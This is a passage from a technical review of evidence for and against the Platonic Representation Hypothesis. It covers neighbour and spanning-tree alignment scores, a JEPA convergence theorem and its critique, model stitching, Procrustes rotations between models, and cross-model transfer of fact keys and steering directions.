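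The measure is global in the sense that the links must join all the items, including the animals to the vehicles, though a single link may be short. All 204 model pairs scored above chance after calibration, and agreement generally increased with model size. The tree scores ranked the pairs in almost the same order as the nearest-neighbour scores, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

Such a close match suggests that the two measures detect much the same thing. Shi and colleagues explain that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Both shared links in the example are nearest-neighbour links, as were about 88% of the shared links in the vision and language models they studied. The models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would produce, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number grows with model size. The evidence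 that relations converge at the global scale is therefore much weaker than the tree scores suggest.

You and colleagues' second experiment is more informative. They kept the shared neighbours and links but gave each one a weight that depends on how well its lengths d_A and d_B in the two models agree:

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

Here τ is a tolerance, not the threshold from the permutation test. They first rescaled the distances in each model to a common range. If a pair of items is twice as far apart in one model as in the other, its weight is 0.5 when τ is 1 and 0.001 when τ is 0.1. The table shows how much of the calibrated score remained.

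| Tolerance τ | Nearest neighbours | Spanning trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter weights would lower the scores of any two models that aren't identical, but they also weakened the link between language-model size and alignment. From the loosest to the strictest setting, the average rank correlation between the two fell from 0.74 to 0.29 for neighbours and from 0.65 to 0.13 for trees. Larger models are thus more similar in which items they group together, but there is much less evidence that they are more similar in how far apart they place those items.

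### A theorem about joint-embedding models

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun's *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* offered a mathematical proof of when convergence should occur for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA is trained on pairs of related inputs, called positive pairs, and rewarded for giving both inputs in a pair similar vectors. A second term in the training objective stops it from giving every input the same vector.

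The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states.
- Each kind of data shows every state in a way that identifies it uniquely.
- The positive pairs in each kind of data connect the same states equally often.
- Training finds the best possible solution.
- That solution is unique up to rotation.

If g_m(z) is how data of kind m shows state z, and f_m is the network trained on that data, then

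f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m h(z)

The function h is the same for every kind of data, and Q_m is a rotation or reflection. The proof is that if pictures and captions both identify the states, and the pairs connect the same states, then the two training problems differ only in how they label the states, so they have the same solutions.

Most of the difficulty comes from the last assumption. In the simplest version, the network's outputs must each have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and must be uncorrelated with one another. The best solution then consists of the patterns over states whose values agree most within positive pairs. Suppose the three best patterns have correlations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. A network with two outputs learns the first two, up to a rotation. If the second and third were tied at 0.7, it could learn either one, so two networks might learn different representations.

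Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction, the usual training task for language models, meets these conditions poorly. Each positive pair is a passage and the token that follows it. The two share the author's wording and style as well as the subject, and no image encoder can match the wording. The task also fixes the hidden states only up to an invertible linear map, which can change the distances between them. They call their argument about wording a heuristic because the theorem doesn't strictly cover this kind of training.

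Their experiments support the prediction. They trained the same text encoder in different ways on Flickr captions and compared each version with a separately trained image encoder.

| Training of the text encoder | Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 |
|---|---|
| Match different captions of one image | 0.062 |
| Match parts of one caption | 0.047 |
| Predict the next token | 0.042 |
| Predict the next token in two joined captions of one image | 0.043 |
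| None (random weights) | 0.010 |

The fourth row suggests that the training objective matters, because seeing two captions of the same image barely helped next-token prediction. On a much larger collection of web text, matching captions needed 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction to reach about the same alignment. After an encoder with 109 million parameters was trained on the texts of 940 million images, its alignment with the vision model DINOv2 was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for the much larger language model Qwen2.5-72B.

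This doesn't show that text alone leads to the same representation as images. The text encoder never processed an image, but the captions were grouped by image, and that grouping contains visual information. In the web collection, an image-captioning model also wrote two of the three texts for each image.

### When the solution is not unique

In November 2026, Xin Li pointed out in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that the theorem conflicts with Balestriero and LeCun's recommendation to pair two observations of one scene. If every observation identifies its state, both observations in such a pair show the same state. Every pattern over states then agrees perfectly within pairs, so all the patterns tie and the solution is not unique.

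Suppose a network has one output and three equally likely states. One network could give the states the values 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and another could give them 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both sets of values have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and both networks match every positive pair perfectly, so both are optimal. But their outputs are uncorrelated, and no rotation or reflection can turn one set of values into the other, because with one output the only possible change is a change of sign.

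The theorem's formal statement allows positive pairs to connect different but related states, so the theorem can still apply to such pairs. But the experiments don't establish that the solution is unique in that case. The experiments also violate the second assumption, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge, because a caption does not identify everything in an image. Li accepts the experiments as evidence that some pairs produce better alignment than others, but not as evidence of convergence up to rotation.

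One result holds despite Li's objection. Balestriero and LeCun proved that if an encoder uses part of its output to represent details such as wording, its mismatch with an encoder of another kind of data can't fall below a certain level. If neither encoder represents such details, that minimum is zero, but this doesn't guarantee that the two align at all.

### Shared reality or shared circumstances

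*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers another possible explanation for the same alignment. It proposes that two systems share representations to the extent that they developed under similar constraints, not because they approach a single best model of reality. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee's Umwelt, for example, includes ultraviolet light but not red. A network's Umwelt depends on its architecture, data and objective.

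Vision models learn from photographs that people took of human surroundings, often sorted into categories that people named, and language models learn from what people wrote. The similarity between their representations might therefore show only that both learned from the world as humans perceive and describe it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias, since researchers often try to build systems that perform like humans.

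The two hypotheses differ most clearly in how they explain what models do not share. Bosch and colleagues argue that if all good models approach one optimum, the differences should be errors peculiar to each model, but if each model adapts to its own constraints, some differences should be systematic and useful. In support of the second view, they cite vision models that rely on texture where people rely on shape, along with many examples from animals. Mahner and colleagues' result also fits the second view, because the dimensions that did not recur across models were as important to the models that had them as the shared dimensions were.

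Differences between random seeds are harder to explain this way. Two runs of one model that differ only in their random seed share the same data, architecture and objective, so their Umwelten should be identical. Yet their neurons, attention heads and arithmetic representations can differ considerably. Bosch and colleagues count such differences as evidence against a single optimum, but these differences are not evidence that networks adapt to different constraints.

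Bosch and colleagues propose separating the hypotheses by comparing models with much less human-centred training, for example on smell or echolocation. If these models still aligned with ordinary vision and language models, a common optimum would become more plausible. Researchers would need to specify in advance which constraints matter, because otherwise the Umwelt hypothesis could explain any amount of overlap after the fact. Even strong alignment would not by itself show that models know the structure of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes such knowledge from a shared statistical model of the data, and argues that claiming it requires an account of what makes a representation about one thing rather than another.

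### Shared directions in the weights

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) proposes that networks with the same architecture use nearly the same few directions in weight space, whatever their task or initial weights. This is a stronger claim than similarity between hidden states.

The method takes the weights of one layer from many models, subtracts their average, and finds the directions that account for most of the remaining variation. It then rebuilds each model from the average and its components along those directions. The collections included about 500 vision transformers, 50 fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B, 177 GPT-2 models, and 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B. A LoRA adapter is a small set of weight changes that adapts a model to a new task.

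In each collection, a few directions captured most of the variation. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt all but the first and last layers of vision transformers from 16 directions. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 94.1% for models in the collection, and from 91.3% to 87.8% for five models outside it. Rebuilding the Mistral adapters from the leftover directions worked much worse. That comparison is weak evidence of universality, because the method chooses the main directions for capturing the most variation.

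A common ancestor could explain much of this result. The Mistral adapters all modify one base model, and the LLaMA models are fine-tuned versions of another. Kaushik and colleagues did not filter the vision transformers, so many of them may also come from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of the original weights nearly unchanged, so the ancestor's weights can appear in the average, or its main directions can appear as shared ones, depending on the version of the method. The adapters avoid this problem because they contain only changes to the base model. The adapter results suggest that adapting one base model to many tasks requires similar kinds of change, but they don't show that independent training runs converge.

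The paper's mathematical analysis has the same restriction. Its link between functions and weights assumes that all the models start from the same pretrained weights and stay close to them. Kaushik and colleagues present the analysis as motivation, not as a proof of universality.

Networks trained from scratch provide a better test because their results are harder to attribute to a shared starting model, but there were few of them. The average accuracy of nine ResNet-50 image classifiers fell from 81.00% to 77.91% after rebuilding. Twenty networks that each generate one three-dimensional shape could still generate it after rebuilding. However, the order of neurons in separately trained networks is arbitrary, so it is unclear why directions defined over particular neurons should match.

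One could check this by randomly reordering the neurons of each ResNet in a way that preserves its function. Directions that depend on matching neurons should then no longer be shared. If the weights could still be rebuilt just as well, the original result would show only that the method keeps enough directions to approximate unrelated weights. Even a positive result would apply to one architecture at a time, because Kaushik and colleagues have no way to compare subspaces across architectures.

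## Using one model's hidden states inside another, 2021 to 2026

Two networks can have nearly identical geometry even though one lacks information the other needs. In the earlier CKA example, the network with the tenfold animal output and the network with only the animal neuron have a CKA of 0.99995. But the second network has no information about outdoor scenes, so its hidden states could not replace the first network's in a task that requires that information. A more direct test is to put one network's hidden states into another and see whether the receiving network still works.

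### Model stitching

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, ran this test on image classifiers, extending a method that Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi had introduced in 2015. They joined the early layers of one trained network (the donor) to the later layers of another (the recipient). They froze both parts and trained only a small connecting layer s between them. If r is the donor's early part and A_{>ℓ} is the part of recipient A after layer ℓ, the stitching penalty is

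min over s of L(A_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A)

Here L is the error on test images, and ∘ joins one part to the next. The penalty measures how much higher the recipient's error is with the donor's early layers than with its own. The connecting layer applied the same linear map at every position in the image.

For networks that differed only in their seed, the penalty was at most 3 percentage points at every layer. It was at most 5 points when the donor was trained on ImageNet without labels and the recipient with labels. In a smaller comparison of this kind, CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the penalty never exceeded 3 points. CKA can therefore miss a correspondence that the recipient can use.

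Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric score like CKA cannot. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Early layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but the reverse did not work.

### Does the connecting layer do the work?

A trained connecting layer might solve the task itself instead of translating between the two networks. To check this, Bansal and colleagues used a donor with random weights. The combined network performed poorly, especially when joined at later layers, so the connecting layer can't make up for an untrained donor. But this doesn't show that the connecting layer reproduces the hidden states the recipient normally receives.

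Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found reason to doubt that high accuracy after connecting two networks shows that they share representations. In small image classifiers, they fed the output of a late layer of the donor into a much earlier layer of the recipient and still got high accuracy, although the recipient then repeated processing that the donor had already done. They suggested that the connecting layer finds different hidden states that happen to give the right answer.

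Balogh and Jelasity's *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) tested this with ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers. They compared connecting layers trained on the task with connecting layers fitted only to reproduce the recipient's usual hidden states. A sensible measure should rate each layer as most similar to itself. Ideally, it should also match each layer to the same layer in a network trained from another seed. The table shows how often each measure did so.

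| Measure | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, transformer | Other seed, ResNet-18 | Other seed, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching, fitted to hidden states | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

When the connecting layers were trained on the task, some model layers seemed more similar to a different layer than to themselves. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to the connecting layers producing hidden states unlike any the receiving model normally processes.

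In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) even stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers. This can work because the connecting layer only has to map each class to some state that the recipient labels correctly. If the noise forms one cluster per class, a linear map can usually do that, although the noise contains no information about the images except their class.

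Fitting the hidden states directly avoids this problem, but *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that it can be too strict because it also penalizes errors that the later layers would ignore. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the connecting layer so that the recipient's later layers produce their usual hidden states.

### Finding the best rotation

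We can restrict the connecting layer further by allowing it only to rotate or reflect the hidden states. It then preserves the distances between them and can't amplify a weak signal. Finding the best such map is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem.

Let the columns of A be the donor's hidden states for a set of inputs and the columns of B the recipient's, after subtracting each network's average. We want the rotation R that brings RA as close as possible to B. Since a rotation doesn't change the size of A,

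‖RA − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀBAᵀ)

The best R therefore makes the trace (tr) as large as possible. We can write BAᵀ as UDVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, in which U and V are rotations or reflections and D is diagonal with no negative entries. Then

tr(RᵀBAᵀ) = tr(QD) = Σᵢ qᵢᵢdᵢ, where Q = VᵀRᵀU

Q is also a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries is larger than 1. The sum is greatest when Q is the identity matrix, which gives R = UVᵀ.

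Suppose two models have two-dimensional hidden states for the names of countries. We use the first four countries in the table to determine the map between the two models' hidden states, and France to test it.

| Country | Donor | Recipient | Donor after rotation and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3.22) |
| Japan | (−2, 0) | (0, −3) | (0, −3.22) |
| Kenya | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (−1.61, 0) |
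| Peru | (0, −1) | (2, 0) | (1.61, 0) |
| France | (1, 1) | – | (−1.61, 1.61) |

For the first four, BAᵀ has rows (0, −4) and (12, 0). Its decomposition has U with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), D with diagonal entries 12 and 4, and V equal to the identity, so R is a quarter turn. The recipient's states are larger overall by a factor of √26/√10, or 1.61. The map gets every direction right, but a single scale can't match both lengths, because the line from Germany to Japan is 1.5 times as long in the recipient and the line from Kenya to Peru is twice as long.

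A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters, half as many as an arbitrary linear map. This makes it flexible enough that a good fit means little unless the map also works on new inputs.

Balogh and Jelasity note that *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) described rotations as unpromising for stitching. Rotations are more promising for transformers, because their residual streams can be rotated freely.

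### Nine seeds of Pythia

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tried rotations on models that differ only in their random seed. McCann trained an SAE on the residual stream of one Pythia-70m model, then used it to reconstruct the residual streams of eight others. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average.

Without a rotation, the average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across the six layers and was negative from the third layer onward. With a rotation fitted on one batch of text, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

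The rotations were as large as random ones. The distance of a rotation from the identity matrix I is

‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2 tr(R))

where d is the number of dimensions. The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, which gives a distance of about 32 for Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions. The average measured distance was 31.99. The coordinates even change within a single training run. When McCann carried an SAE between step 3,000 and step 143,000, the score was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one.

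Good reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a much smaller transformer, McCann's SAEs also reconstructed random noise with a score of at least 0.94 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as the hidden states. A high score may therefore require only that the main directions of variation line up. A stricter test checks whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 afterward, so the features corresponded only partly.

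Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. SAEs trained separately on different seeds had decoder directions with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, without any rotation. If the coordinates were unrelated, the best match among 4,096 directions would typically be about 0.16. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights and kept much of their initial decoder directions. If so, the high similarity would be weak evidence about the models.

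McCann also tried to align weights, but only in the smaller transformer, which had learned to check sequences of brackets. Even after a search over reorderings, rescalings and rotations, the worst-matching weight matrices had a mean squared difference of 0.26 to 0.30, far above the target of 0.001. Some of this difference may not matter, since two of the eight attention heads had almost no effect on the output and their weights could vary freely. But the effects of removing each component correlated only 0.52 to 0.69 between models trained from different seeds. Models can therefore have hidden states that match closely after a rotation and still use their components differently.

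### Plato's Key

In *Plato's Key* (November 2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues tested whether a rotation can also connect different language models. They used 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters and no additional training as assistants. Their test builds on the account of factual recall in which the hidden state at the end of a subject's name acts as a key.

The experiment had four steps:

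1. They collected 8,800 facts covering 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. For each of 20 model pairs, they kept the facts that both models could recall and divided them by subject into training, validation and test sets.
2. They recorded both models' hidden states at the last token of each training subject and calculated the best rotation, using fewer than 5,000 facts. They chose the layers that worked best on the validation set.
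3. They gave the recipient a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its hidden state at "Germany" with the donor's converted state for "France".
4. They counted a success if the recipient answered "Paris".

If z_A is the donor's state and μ_A and μ_B are the models' average states, the converted state is

ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

The scale s is the overall spread of the recipient's states divided by that of the donor's, as in the example with countries. The rest of the recipient stays unchanged, and the method doesn't train a connecting layer on the answers.

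The median success rate was 41%, with a range of 34% to 46%. Random and shuffled rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. When the researchers inserted the recipient's own state for "France", the median was only 55%, perhaps because later tokens had already received information about Germany in earlier layers. A perfect translation would therefore score about 55%, not 100%. The gap varied considerably between pairs:

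| Donor | Recipient | Recipient's own state | Converted donor state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 43% |
| GLM-4-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | 44% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63% | 38% |

The median was 43% for the nine pairs of models from the same family and 40% for the 11 pairs from different families, so family resemblance doesn't explain the result. But Llama-3.1-8B was the donor or recipient in ten of those 11 pairs, so the evidence for transfer between families depends heavily on one model.

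More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. Ridge regression, which fits an arbitrary linear map with a penalty on large weights, did better in one pair, did worse in 11, and did not differ significantly in eight. The penalty tends to make the converted states too small. After the researchers rescaled them, ridge regression did better than the rotation in four pairs and worse in three. A small trained network did better in one pair and worse in 11. With this many training facts, a rotation seems to capture nearly everything these maps can transfer, although a more flexible map might benefit from more data.

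Cheng and colleagues also converted states from one model to a second and then to a third. The median success rate was 99% of the rate for a direct rotation, so errors hardly accumulated, as we would expect if the models shared an arrangement of facts. When they used only the 256 main directions of variation in each model, the rotation kept a median of 74% of its accuracy. Much, but not all, of the transferable information therefore lies in a small part of the space.

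Cheng and colleagues then tested facts that the recipient stores but fails to recall, which they call dark memories. A converted donor state recovered 18% of them, compared with at most 1.1% for the controls, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). They take this to mean that recall can fail because of a poor key even when the fact is in the weights. But the donor's state might already contain part of the answer. In the tracing experiments, feed-forward layers added a subject's properties at the last token of its name, so a state from after those layers could carry the fact itself. The transfer would still be real, but the recipient would be using the donor's answer instead of retrieving the fact from its own weights.

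The main experiment tests only recall of facts that both models know, which favours agreement. It doesn't show that a rotation can transfer a plan or a step in a calculation. The models probably learned from much of the same public text, such as Wikipedia, which may be why their representations of countries and authors match. The experiment can't separate this explanation from convergence on the structure of the world.

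### Has the Platonic hypothesis been validated?

Two days after *Plato's Key* appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Trask drew much broader conclusions in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (2026). He argued that AI companies are "spending billions of dollars to create copies of the ~same AI". He also suggested that 99.99% of what training produces may already exist in earlier models, and that AI capabilities will probably level off once the world runs out of new concepts. Despite its title, much of the article is conditional on the hypothesis being true.

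The experiment by Cheng and colleagues can't support Trask's claim that different networks learn the same neurons. They transferred hidden states, which can match after a rotation even if no neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues found that few neurons recur even when the same model is trained from different random seeds.

The experiment doesn't support the figure of 99.99% either. Cheng and colleagues kept only facts that both models recall, which left out the knowledge that distinguishes one model from another, so their results can't show how much of a new model is new. All 12 models were language models, so the experiment also doesn't test Trask's claim that training on images yields the same neurons as training on text.

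### From words to images

Other work has tried rotations between text and images. Balestriero and LeCun used one to turn separately trained encoders into an image captioner. In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether a rotation preserves the effect that a direction has on a model's output. For each word t, they calculated

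v_t = Jᵀu_t

Here u_t is the word's row in the matrix that produces the output scores. J describes how a small change to the hidden state at a chosen layer affects the final hidden state, averaged over many texts. Among all small changes of the same size, a change along v_t raises the word's score the most.

Researchers first fitted rotations between language models from different families, using 6,000 words, and tested them on 300 others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise its score for "puppy" more than its score for "carburetor", so they compared the side effects of a rotated direction with those of the recipient model's own direction. In the middle layers, the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.78 for rotations, 0.85 for the best linear map, and not positive for shuffled rotations.

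The researchers then rotated word directions from language models into Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images. They subtracted the direction for "dog" from the direction for "elephant", rotated the difference, and added it to the hidden states for a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL answered that the photograph showed an elephant. Across 24 such pairs of objects and four language models, this worked 87% of the time, compared with 99% for Qwen3-VL's own directions. When the picture contained two dogs and the researchers changed the hidden states for only one half, Qwen3-VL reported the new object only in that half in 92% of tests.

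In the image generator SDXL, rotated directions produced the new object in 55% of images, compared with 89% for SDXL's own directions. Rotated GloVe embeddings, which only record which words occur in similar contexts, worked 43% of the time in SDXL and 51% in Qwen3-VL. So ordinary word statistics are enough to produce a good part of the effect.

Qwen3-VL and SDXL learned from images paired with text, which could have created the correspondence. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 ImageNet classifiers that had learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes, without any text. The rotations worked both ways in all 437 pairs of classifier and language model. On average, a rotated word direction multiplied the odds of the matching class by about 20.

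This effect was much weaker than that of the classifier's own directions. On a logarithmic scale, the rotated directions achieved 23% of the full effect in the classifiers and 20% in the language models. The best linear map reached only 27% and 23%, so the restriction to rotations explains little of the shortfall. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, and the intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. The rotation therefore transfers broad categories better than individual ones, which agrees with Koepke and colleagues' comparison of nearest neighbours in large collections.

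These classifiers also depended partly on language, because people had chosen the classes and sorted the photographs by name. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels. Their hidden states resemble those of language models, but when Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier on top, the directions that influence its output matched word directions less well than those of a network with random layers did. The match between word directions and image directions may therefore depend on training a vision model to recognize categories that people have named.
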